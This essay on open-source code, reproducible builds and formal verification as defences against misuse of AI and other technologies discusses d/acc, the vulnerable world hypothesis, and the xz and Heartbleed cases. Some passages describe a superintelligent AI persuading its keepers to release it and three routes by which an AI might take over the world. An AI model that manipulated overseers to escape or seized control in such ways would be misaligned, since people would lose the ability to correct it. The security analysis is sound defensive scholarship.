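# Open-sourcing and verifiable software security as defences against the misuse of powerful technologies

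## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to guard against?

Open and verifiable security is a strategy for limiting the damage that people or AI systems can do with powerful technologies. Its advocates want to make the computers everyone depends on very hard to break into, publish the designs so that anyone can check and copy them, and back the most important security claims with mathematical proof. They offer this as an alternative, or at least a supplement, to controlling who may have dangerous technology and watching those who might misuse it. The techniques are old (computer-checked proof goes back nearly sixty years), but their use as a defence against catastrophe is more recent. A 2017 paper from the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with future technologies, and later essays by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, make the case for it.

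### The kind of harm at issue

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it. It also runs smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. In 2016 The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract, lost about US$60 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Its code contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner did not intend. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) recounts that the code had passed an initial review and that the bug was already known. Hackers only had to turn it into an exploit, a working method of attack.

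Developers normally remove a flaw from a program by issuing a patch, which protects only those who install it. Nobody could patch The DAO, because a contract's code on Ethereum cannot be changed after launch. The community instead changed the software of the whole network, creating a version of Ethereum in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues thought this set a terrible precedent, because the appeal of such systems had been that no authority could overrule them.

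The DAO was open source, meaning that its licence let anyone read, use, change and share the code, but this did not protect it. According to the 2017 paper, it lacked more review or, preferably, formal verification, which is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input the proof covers. The property must first be stated in a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A fund's specification might include the rule that nobody can withdraw more than their share.

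Peterson and colleagues worried most about a cyberattack on the US electricity grid, which would be far more serious than the loss of a cryptocurrency fund. They cited an estimate from Lloyd's, the insurance market, that such an attack could cause up to $1 trillion in damage, not counting deaths. They expected repairs to take months, arguably years, leaving a region of several states without power in the meantime.

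AI is relevant because it can find software vulnerabilities and some models are freely available. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. If such a model can find flaws in a power station's software, anyone with a copy can use it to do so, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The power station's engineers can also use the model to find the flaws first. Specialists call a tool or piece of knowledge "dual use" when it can serve both protection and harm.

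### From nanotechnology to d/acc

Peterson and colleagues were mainly concerned with two technologies that did not yet exist: machinery that builds objects with atomic precision, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI that exceeds human ability at every intellectual task. They reasoned that a world safe from AGI would have to be safe from cyberattack, because an AGI could carry out cyberattacks. Confining the first AGI would not be enough, because knowledge of how to build others would spread and some people would release theirs. The only limits on the released systems would then be rules enforced by other computers, and those rules are only as secure as the computers enforcing them. Peterson and colleagues therefore treated cybersecurity as a precondition for managing the other risks.

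They added that, to the degree that a system is formally secure, its security does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is, because no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. This claim explains much of the appeal of proof in this debate. If engineers can build formally secure systems at all, they can do so before AGI arrives.

The qualification "to the degree" matters because every guarantee has a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof itself does not check. Peterson and colleagues' best example was seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of security, and they conceded that its proof assumes an accurate model of the hardware. Such proofs also do not cover the people who oversee a system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that a superintelligent AI on perfectly secure hardware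 might persuade its keepers to let it out. Peterson and colleagues replied that this degree of gullibility did not seem plausible to them, and suggested experiments. Their reply is an opinion about human psychology, which a proof about an operating system cannot support.

They also insisted that most of the necessary techniques dated from the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the resources that someone has explicitly given it. The obstacle was that a computing industry worth trillions of dollars had been built on systems nobody could secure. They hoped to grow secure systems inside the existing ones until the old ones became unnecessary, much as building codes make a city safer from earthquakes by requiring owners to reinforce their buildings whenever they renovate.

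Buterin reached a similar position by arguing about technology in general. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin replied a month later with *My techno-optimism* (2023), which agreed that delay does enormous harm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He pointed out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, not because of market forces. He named his position d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential.

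The central concept is the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to stop them. Buterin argues that this balance shapes politics. Switzerland can hand power down to its cantons partly because mountains make it hard to invade, whereas open steppe has tended to produce bad government. Where attack is easy, people look for a protector, who may then stay in power. The geographical evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, and Buterin gives Swiss political strategy part of the credit, but the mechanism is clear enough to examine in software.

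A smaller experience of Buterin's own seems to have mattered as much. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, through which Ethereum's users fund projects of common benefit. After a quarrel over social media personalities who had received large sums, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. He writes in *My techno-optimism* that lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that communities can reward good things far more easily than they can agree on whom to punish. A defence avoids this difficulty if it works without anyone having to judge who is in the wrong. Computer security is the clearest case, because people rarely dispute who the attacker is when someone breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet.

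The idea attracted a small movement. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, also promoted "def/acc", a programme for founders of defensive start-ups. In November 2024 Ethereum's developer conference held a day of d/acc talks, ranging from cryptography to biological defence, which ended with a panel of Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (*d/acc closing panel*, 2024). Two months later, Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) restated the position by considering what happens without each of its parts. In his view, decentralised acceleration with no preference for defence leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe or to a self-appointed protector. Defence without decentralisation puts a central authority in charge, which may itself be the source of the danger. Defence without acceleration loses the benefits of growth and gives the advantage to whoever cheats.

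### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Buterin acknowledges that d/acc builds on an older principle, differential technological development. Bostrom proposed it in the early 2000s as a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Under this principle, the order in which technologies arrive matters even if their arrival is inevitable. Suppose an easy way to find flaws in software and an easy way to prove software free of them are both coming. A society that gets the proofs first will have far less trouble over the next decade than one that gets them second, even if both end up with the same tools.

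The principle requires someone to sort technologies by whether they favour attack or defence, and some are hard to classify. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin acknowledges that some technologies fall on both sides and that their role may change over time. Nuclear weapons favour attack, for example, but he counts nuclear power as neutral. He regards such cases as ambiguity at the edges, like disputes over what "freedom" includes. This understates the problem for software, where the ambiguity affects central cases. A program that finds vulnerabilities is among the most useful tools for both defenders and attackers.

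The original principle calls for both slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but Buterin's 2023 essay dealt mainly with speeding up. He conceded in *d/acc: one year later* that the essay had offered no specific strategy for slowing anything down, beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

### The argument in steps

Neither Buterin nor the 2017 authors set the case out as a formal argument, but their texts support this reconstruction.

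1. Dangerous capabilities will spread. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a piece of malware that was among the most advanced ever made until people understood how it worked, after which attackers who could never have built it reused its methods. Buterin estimates that what is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. Publication may speed this up, which raises a question the premise does not settle: does open release help those who want to do harm?

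2. Policing every actor is infeasible, or oppressive where it is feasible. Satellites can see a good deal of a nuclear weapons programme. A small biological laboratory gives an inspector almost nothing to look at, and the illegal drug trade has survived decades of enforcement. Even if this is right, defence may have a policing problem of its own, because the power to find and fix flaws could gather in a few companies or governments. Who would control the defensive capability?

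3. Much of the harm passes through insecure systems. The electricity grid is the plain case. The premise says "much" and not "all", and its value depends on whether better-secured software would favour defenders over attackers or would merely send attackers elsewhere.

4. Engineers can make those systems secure. The whole technical programme rests here. It depends on what a mathematical proof of security establishes, on how far AI has lowered the cost of such proofs, and on whether anyone can check the hardware underneath as well.

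5. Openness lets everyone check the result and share it. A user who has a computer-checked proof need not read the entire program, only the statements that the proof establishes. Rival states might also accept a common defence if each could inspect the design, and know that the others had done so. Whether publishing a system's design makes it more secure, as opposed to easier to inspect, is a further matter.

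6. So the world becomes more resilient without central control. This is the conclusion, and it needs something that the premises leave out, namely that people adopt the secure systems. Who would pay for them, and who would use them?

The proposal depends entirely on engineers being able to make important systems secure. It depends less on the argument against policing. If policing turned out to be workable and humane, the proposal would be less urgent, but secure software would still be worth having.

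The premise about insecure systems limits what the proposal can do. In *d/acc: one year later* Buterin lists three ways in which an AI might take over the world: by hacking our computers, by creating a "super-plague", or by persuading us to trust it or to distrust one another. Verified software defends directly against hacking, but against a plague it can only support other defences. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which thousands of people share readings from air sensors, because cryptography with formally proved properties keeps the data from leaking. The proofs matter in that story, but air filters provide most of the protection. This is why d/acc as a whole also covers vaccines, ventilation and resilient supply chains, whose benefits should not be counted in the case for open, verified software.

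### The alternative: restriction and monitoring

The main rival to this argument is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make in a kitchen, and inventions cannot be undone. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes almost certain unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can do little to prevent crimes, no institution can solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will want to use such a technology to cause destruction.

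Bostrom's two general remedies are far more effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears, which streams encrypted video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. He offers it as an illustration, not a plan for immediate adoption, and describes its dangers. One milder measure that follows the same logic is restricted access, which means giving a capable AI model or tool only to vetted users.

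Buterin quotes the freedom tag as the extreme end of a spectrum and objects to the whole spectrum because the risk often comes from central institutions. His examples from the Covid pandemic include the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also ran nine polls on social media, reported in *My techno-optimism*, asking whether people would prefer a single body to hold a monopoly on advanced AI with a decade's head start or a ten-year delay for everyone. The delay won in all nine. The samples were small and self-selected, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but they are consistent with his observation that nobody has yet named an institution that most people would trust with the job.

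None of this answers Bostrom's strongest argument. If a black ball is a weapon against which no affordable defence exists, then developing defences faster achieves nothing. In advocating d/acc, Buterin has to assume that such weapons are rare or far off, while Bostrom has to assume that a world government with total surveillance would not itself be a catastrophe. There is little evidence for either assumption, and which one looks safer depends on the technology. Buterin's looks safer for software than for biology, because flaws in a program can be fixed by rewriting it, which isn't possible with the human body.

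The two camps also overlap. Peterson and colleagues rejected top-down surveillance but not all monitoring. They favoured a decentralised network of automatic monitors that would reveal nothing to any human unless an event met criteria fixed in advance. Their precedent was ThinThread, a programme that William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency dropped it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later ran a similar system without those protections. On this view, verified open software would make monitoring tolerable because citizens could check that the system does only what its operators promise. Peterson and colleagues even imagined such a network holding an effective monopoly of force against weapons built with nanotechnology. They admitted that each side would be tempted to strike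 before the shared defence was in place, and that they had no simple answer.

Buterin too has moved some way towards restriction. The criticism he found most compelling, from AI safety researchers, was that defensive technology might need decades while superintelligence might arrive in a few years. In *d/acc: one year later* he responded with two measures. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a disaster, which would give them a reason to secure it. The second, for use if liability proved too weak, is a pause button that would stop industrial AI chips from working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would cover all such chips or none, so that no government could quietly exempt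 its own army. The pause button is still central control over a technology, and Buterin defends it only as a temporary measure to give the defences more time.

### A narrower target

In his September 2025 essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*, Buterin set a short-term goal of making every layer of the stack open, from the chip to the application, for high-security uses in which speed matters little. These uses include approving payments and signing documents, which take very little computation, but not training AI models, which takes a great deal. The case for open, verified systems does not require rebuilding all of computing at once, and Buterin no longer frames it that way.

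The restriction to slow uses deals with an objection that Peterson and colleagues could not overcome in 2017. They observed that a security mechanism that costs even 3 per cent more than the insecure version is very unlikely to spread. They then sketched a processor whose owners could check it for hidden tampering, estimated that it would be at least ten times slower than an ordinary chip, and called it "hopelessly unadoptable". That verdict is hard to dispute for a general-purpose computer, but a device that signs a few documents a day can be ten times slower without its owner noticing.

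By 2026 AI had made software security more pressing. Buterin (2026), in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, expects AI's skill at finding bugs to be a severe but temporary problem, because AI can also write the proofs that had been too laborious for people. He thinks the eventual balance will favour defenders more than the old one did. He disagrees with programmers who had concluded that defenders would have to spend more on AI computation than attackers do, and with others who thought developers should stop publishing their code. He treats proof as an addition to methods that were already reducing flaws, such as programming languages that enforce memory safety, which means a program never reads or writes memory it should not touch.

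Buterin's design divides software into a secure core and insecure edges. The core should be small, and its builders should use whatever effort AI saves them to make it more trustworthy. He would include at least part of the operating system's kernel, Ethereum, the systems behind connected devices and, he hopes, the hardware for computations that do not need much speed. Everything else runs in sandboxes, closed compartments with only the permissions that each task requires. Bugs at the edges may increase as AI produces hasty code, but Buterin accepts minor ones because flawed software is often better than none.

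He acknowledges that proof has limits inside the core as well. It shows that a program matches its specification, which may differ from what people wanted. It can also miss side channels, which leak secrets through physical or timing behaviour rather than through a program's intended output. A more practical difficulty is deciding what belongs in the core and what belongs at the edge. A wallet's core is obviously the key that authorises payments. In a hospital, the software that schedules operations, reports test results and orders drugs is large, changes often and would mostly sit at the edge, yet patients can die when it stops.

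## Does publishing a system's design make it more secure?

The idea that a system should stay secure even after its design is published comes from nineteenth-century cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised the designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works, so that only the key has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because an army can quickly replace a compromised key, whereas replacing a compromised method means re-equipping and retraining everyone.

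The principle concerns what designers may rely on and does not imply that publication adds any security. That stronger claim came from the open-source movement. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1998), the programmer Eric Raymond argued that with enough people looking at a program, every bug becomes easy for someone to solve. The claim is harder to defend for software than for ciphers. A good cipher is short, and experts attack it for years before anyone depends on it. An operating system has millions of lines of code and contains undiscovered flaws, which publication exposes to defenders and attackers alike.

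Openness lets more people look for flaws. It also lets users confirm that the program they run matches the published code, and lets people who distrust one another rely on the same system. Attackers gain little from the last two benefits, so the dispute over whether openness helps them is mostly about the search for flaws.

### Does the program match the published code?

Programmers write readable source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the machine code that computers run. Most users download the machine code. Whoever controls the computer that did the translation could add a back door (a hidden way in) that no reader of the source code would see.

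Reproducible builds close this gap. The developers record which compiler and other tools they used, then remove whatever makes two translations of the same code differ, such as the time of day or the order in which a computer lists its files. Anyone who repeats the process should then get the same file, bit for bit. Several people do this on unrelated computers and publish the file's fingerprint, a short number calculated from its contents. A user only has to compare the fingerprint of a download with the published ones. To insert a back door undetected, an attacker would have to compromise all those computers in the same way. Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, began this work in 2013 and can now reproduce more than 90% of its packages in its own tests.

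The compiler is still a problem. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it translates the program that checks passwords.
2. The attacker alters it again so that, whenever it translates the source code of a compiler, it adds both alterations to the new compiler.
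3. The attacker deletes all trace of the alterations from the compiler's source code.

Anyone who uses the altered compiler to build the compiler from its clean source gets another altered compiler. Reproducible builds do not reveal this if everyone starts from the same altered copy, because they all produce the same altered file.

In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure to Thompson's attack. The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. The resulting compiler will differ from the suspect in its machine code, because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as the source specifies. The investigator then uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect contains no trap, the final file matches it bit for bit. The attack escapes detection only if the suspect and the second compiler contain the same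 trap. In 2023 the GNU Guix project instead built its tools in stages from a 357-byte program, short enough for a person to check by hand. The operating-system kernel and processor that ran those stages remain in the trusted computing base.

### Being secure and being known to be secure

Buterin distinguishes between a system that is secure and one that is commonly known to be secure, meaning that everyone knows it is secure and knows that everyone else does too. The safety of commercial aircraft is close to common knowledge. Few passengers could judge an aircraft's design, but investigators publish the causes of crashes, anyone can see how rare crashes are, and airlines from countries hostile to each other fly the same models.

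Voting machines need common knowledge more than almost any other computer does, because an election has to convince the losers. A machine with secret software might fail to do this even if it counts every vote correctly. Publishing the code may not be enough. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the machines used in the 2005 federal election because citizens could not check the essential steps of the count without special technical knowledge. Few voters can read source code, so most would have to rely on experts, though open code at least lets each party choose its own experts.

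Defendants need to be convinced that the breathalysers used as evidence against them are reliable. In New Jersey, people charged with drunk driving obtained an expert examination of the source code of the state's device. In 2008 the state's supreme court found the device reliable enough to use, with safeguards, and ordered that a programming error revealed by the examination be corrected. This process gave drivers a fairer test and prosecutors better evidence.

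A government likewise cannot tell a rival state's well-made closed software from software with a back door, so it has reason to reject both. A supplier can show its code to selected inspectors instead of publishing it, but the inspectors then need to know that it is the code actually in use. Britain set up a centre to examine equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could not confirm that the inspected code was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's builds were not repeatable. Britain had learned a good deal about Huawei's engineering from the inspections but had not gained the assurance they were meant to provide.

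### Anderson's symmetry result

Ross Anderson modelled the argument about extra eyes mathematically in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), and showed that under certain assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He assumed a large system with many bugs, where testers try inputs at random, fix each bug they find and introduce no new ones. Attackers search in the same way.

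Suppose that a particular bug has a probability ε of showing itself in any one test. The chance that it is still undiscovered after *t* tests is about e^(−εt), so it adds ε·e^(−εt) to the chance that the next test will find something. Adding up over all the bugs gives the failure rate:

E(t) = Σ ε·e^(−εt)

Easy bugs disappear early, and very rare ones add almost nothing individually. Most of the failure rate therefore comes from bugs that take roughly *t* tests to find. Suppose also that bugs are spread evenly across scales of difficulty, with as many needing 100 to 1,000 tests as needing 1,000 to 10,000. Their density is then k/ε, where *k* reflects the initial quality of the code. The sum becomes the integral of k·e^(−εt), which gives:

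E(t) ≈ k/t

Anderson derives this distribution of bugs using an argument from statistical mechanics. The formula also fits what engineers had seen in IBM's mainframes since the 1980s, where reliability grew only in proportion to testing time.

Now suppose that withholding the source code makes every bug λ times harder for everyone to find. The defenders' *t* tests find only as many bugs as t/λ tests would with the source, leaving enough bugs that an attacker with the source would have a success rate of λk/t. But the attacker doesn't have the source either and works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to k/t.

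Suppose each test takes an hour, with k = 1 and λ = 7. After 10,000 hours of testing on open code, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a new flaw. On closed code, the same testing is only as effective as 1,429 hours on open code, so an attacker with the source code would need about that long. Without the source code, the search takes seven times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

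The cancellation works only if the failure rate falls as 1/t. It fails for a small program with a single remaining bug that takes about 100 hours to find in open code. After 1,000 hours of testing, testers of the open version have almost certainly removed the bug, while testers of the closed version have about a one-in-four chance of having missed it. After ten hours, the bug is probably still there in both versions, and closing the code slows the attacker down. Openness therefore suits small programs that receive heavy scrutiny, the kind Buterin wants in his secure core.

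Some readers took the result to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones, as Anderson noted in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005). His 2002 paper had already described several ways in which real life breaks the symmetry:

- A vendor's own staff can read source code that outsiders cannot. Anderson thought this mattered little, because tens of thousands of outside testers would soon outdo a few dozen employees even if λ were 100.
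- When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search open code for places where it applies. Checking a closed program takes longer.
- Vendors may be slow to fix what testers find. IBM typically fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time someone reported it. Another vendor, which had nine months' notice before Anderson's team published a flaw, spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame.
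- Attackers can concentrate on one neglected component. Volunteers tend to fix the failures that irritate them, and are unlikely to study Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might.
- A large stock of rare bugs favours attackers, whether the code is open or closed. If a system has a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find, an attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having found that same bug.

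### Heartbleed, xz and the comparisons

Heartbleed is the standard example of a flaw in public code that hardly anyone read. It was in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. A version released in March 2012 omitted a check on the length of a message, which let anyone who connected to a server read pieces of its memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. About two years later, a Google researcher found the flaw by going through the source code, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving its testing tools. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time. *Open-Source Security*, a set of lecture notes from Loyola University Chicago, says that most open code has few readers.

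The xz backdoor of 2024 was deliberate. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in almost every Linux system. In 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that the project was too slow and pressed Collin to share control. By 2023 Tan was publishing official releases. The February 2024 release contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take over many Linux servers through their remote-login program.

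Tan had disguised most of the harmful code as test data in the public repository. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, from which many Linux distributions build their own versions. People who read the repository could not see the whole attack, and a reproducible build from the package would have included the back door. Reproducible builds could have exposed it only if someone had also checked that the package matched the repository.

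Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the back door in xz by accident. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the back door had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Open code made Freund's investigation much easier, but the slow logins prompted it.

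Openness had also given the attacker a way to gain control of the project. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the malicious releases of xz, and of the open-source packages infected by the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that the projects already trusted. Vetting strangers would not have stopped either attack at that stage, and Chiang blames a lack of review and poor control over permissions. Closed code is also vulnerable to this kind of attack. In 2020 hackers inserted a back door into network-management software that SolarWinds sent to as many as 18,000 customers, and the back door went unnoticed for months.

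Individual cases can support either side, and statistical comparisons have not settled the question. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Guido Schryen compared 17 widely used open and closed packages and found no significant difference in the severity of their published vulnerabilities. How well a project patched depended more on its policies than on whether its code was open. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that open-source projects released patches faster than closed vendors. Sam Ransbotham (2010) studied intrusion alerts from hundreds of firms and found that attackers exploited flaws in open-source software sooner and more often than flaws in closed software.

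These findings are compatible, since openness could speed up both repair and attack. But all three studies start from published vulnerabilities, so they cannot show how many flaws remain. Counting published vulnerabilities will also make a closely examined project look worse than one that nobody examines. The studies predate AI that can read code, which may have changed the balance between attackers and defenders.

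### When AI can read all public code

In April 2026 Cal.com, which sells scheduling software, closed its production code after five years as an open-source project. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, chief executive Bailey Pumfleet wrote that finding flaws used to take skilled hackers a lot of time, but anyone could now point an AI at public code and scan it systematically. Different AI security products had also found different flaws, so the company could not tell when its code was safe. It kept a separate version, Cal.diy, open for hobbyists. FOSS Force reported that Pumfleet posted "Open source is dead" the next day.

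NHS England, which runs the English health service, soon followed. It told staff that all code repositories must be private by default from 11 May, according to Digital Health News in *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). In a memo quoted in Neowin's *Is this the end*, it blamed AI models capable of "large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning". The order came after researchers warned that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to vetted users, could expose vulnerabilities in open-source software used across the NHS. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, told journalists that restricting the code "will not improve security", according to a report carried by Patient Safety Learning.

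Critics replied that the NHS had acted too late. Terence Eden, in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026), argued that others had already copied the code. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, confirm that independent researchers had archived it, and give estimates of the number of closed repositories that range from nearly 200 to over 850. This is a strong objection to hiding old code but a weaker one to keeping new code private, and the copies become less useful to attackers as the new code diverges from them. Pumfleet says that Cal.com had already rewritten core parts of its production system, including user login.

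On 14 May 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, guidance that told departments to keep code open by default. A team that wants to close code must name the attacker, explain how publication would help them and describe a realistic path to harm. The guidance accepts that source code helps attackers but calls the advantage "usually incremental", because the flaws exist whether or not the code is published and attackers can find many of them by probing a running service. It also warns that teams can feel less urgency to fix flaws when their code is private. It does not measure how much source code helps attackers, and much of the disagreement depends on this.

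A company that closes its code can still run AI scanners on it, an advantage that attackers lack, so the symmetry no longer holds. By Anderson's formula, an attacker's success rate is k/(λ × in-house testing) against the closed program and k/(in-house + outside testing) against the open one. Closing the code is therefore more secure when λ times the in-house testing exceeds the total testing the open version would receive. If λ is 3 and the company does 10,000 hours of testing, closing is better unless outsiders would contribute more than 20,000 hours.

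In 2002 Anderson dismissed the vendor's private advantage because outside testers would do far more testing than its staff. That advantage is harder to dismiss now that a company can buy as much machine testing as it can afford. On this reasoning, Cal.com may have been sensible to close its source code, since few outsiders would study it, but closing the Linux kernel would be a poor choice because many companies have reason to examine it.

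The value of keeping source code closed also depends on λ, which has been falling for years for software that people install on their own machines. Loyola's notes say that testing tools that once worked better with the source came to work just as well from compiled code, and that many Windows exploits then appeared. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which automated systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in programs supplied only in compiled form. By 2026 vetted users of Claude Mythos were scanning both open and closed software, as Risky Bulletin reported in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. These examples don't give a figure for λ, but a vendor who ships compiled programs to customers should not assume that it is large.

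Secrecy is worth more for a service such as Cal.com's, because the code stays on the company's servers and an attacker can see only how the service responds. However, it covers only the code that the company wrote itself. In July 2026 the vulnerability database OSV published *CVE-2025-71389*, a flaw of the highest severity in Cal.com's software. The flaw came from Next.js, an open-source component that thousands of other sites also use.

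Kimmich and John also argue, less convincingly, that a decision to close code because of one powerful model will soon be out of date. They cite findings by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models are only four or five months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. But if powerful models spread quickly, more attackers will be able to scan public code. That is a reason to fix flaws faster, as Kimmich and John recommend, but it could equally be a reason to publish less.

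AI has given defenders some of the reviewers that Raymond hoped for. PHP, a programming language that runs around 70 per cent of websites, is an example. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent about two months auditing PHP's code and found 27 vulnerabilities, as heise reported in *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. While fixing one of them, a developer noticed signs of a deeper problem in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody could show that attackers could use it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying fault on 11 August 2026, with proof that it could give an attacker control of a server. The flaws had been in public code for more than a decade.

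More scrutiny also produces more reports, which people have to check. Over the summer and early autumn of 2026, the PHP team worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at, so he could not ignore them. GitHub and Microsoft tried sorting the findings themselves and reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. In Anderson's formula, the time outsiders spend scanning counts towards defence only if it leads to a repair.

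### What a patch gives away

Publishing a patch reveals where the flaw was. Even when the source code is closed, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and work out how to attack machines that still run the old one. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that a computer could do much of this work, generating exploits for several Microsoft programs from the patches alone, often within minutes.

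Another problem for open-source projects is that a fix often becomes public before the release that contains it. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for projects that have fixed a flaw in their main code but not in the version people use. Bressers (2026) says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that this search used to be very hard and is now very easy.

The time between developers sharing a patch and attackers looking for the flaw has become short. In August 2026, about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, the website of Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, began receiving probes for the same type of flaw, Willison reports. Automated scanning is constant, so this could be a coincidence, but the timing and the match suggest that someone had read the patch. Madhavapeddy then found that his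 own AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

This undermines the embargo, the customary period in which a few developers prepare a fix in secret. The maintainer Jeremy Stanley asked on an open-source security mailing list whether he should assume that others could easily find any flaw found with AI, and stop keeping such flaws secret. Others objected that public AI services are slow and expensive, so only people with enough time and money could repeat a discovery. Stanley (2026) decided to avoid embargoes unless necessary, and to be careful about using shared AI services to write fixes during one.

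PHP's experience suggests that an embargo can be worth the trouble. Its developers spent ten weeks preparing the October patches and arranging for the largest web hosts to get them early. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before release, and word of them leaked the day before release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Even so, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the secrecy had largely held and found no initial wave of mass attacks. He put this down partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, and one of those patches completed an unfinished repair from the October release.

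## What does a mathematical proof of security establish?

Formal verification could show, before release, that a program does not contain some kinds of flaw, so developers would not have to race to patch them later. Testing can rarely show this, because there are too many inputs to try. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need roughly 10^22 years. Testers therefore try a sample of inputs, which shows only whether the program works on that sample.

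Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains the logical difference between a bug report and a proof. A bug report is a claim that the program fails on at least one input, and anyone can confirm it by running the program on that input. A proof is a far stronger claim because it covers all inputs, but a single mistake in what it depends on can make it worthless.

### Specification, model, proof and checker

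The specification comes first. For a short piece of code, it usually consists of a precondition, which states what must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which states what will be true afterwards. An operating system's specification is much longer because it has to describe the correct response to every request a program might make.

A proof also needs a mathematical model of the program and the machine, because it cannot refer directly to a running computer. In such a model, memory might be a list of numbers and each instruction a rule for changing the list. For existing code, a model is usually the best anyone can do, as astrangeattractor points out in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, because the standards that define programming languages are written in ordinary prose, which can be ambiguous or incomplete. Fedorin (2026) stresses in *So You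 Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that the program and the logic use different languages. The expression 1+1 can appear in both with slightly different meanings.

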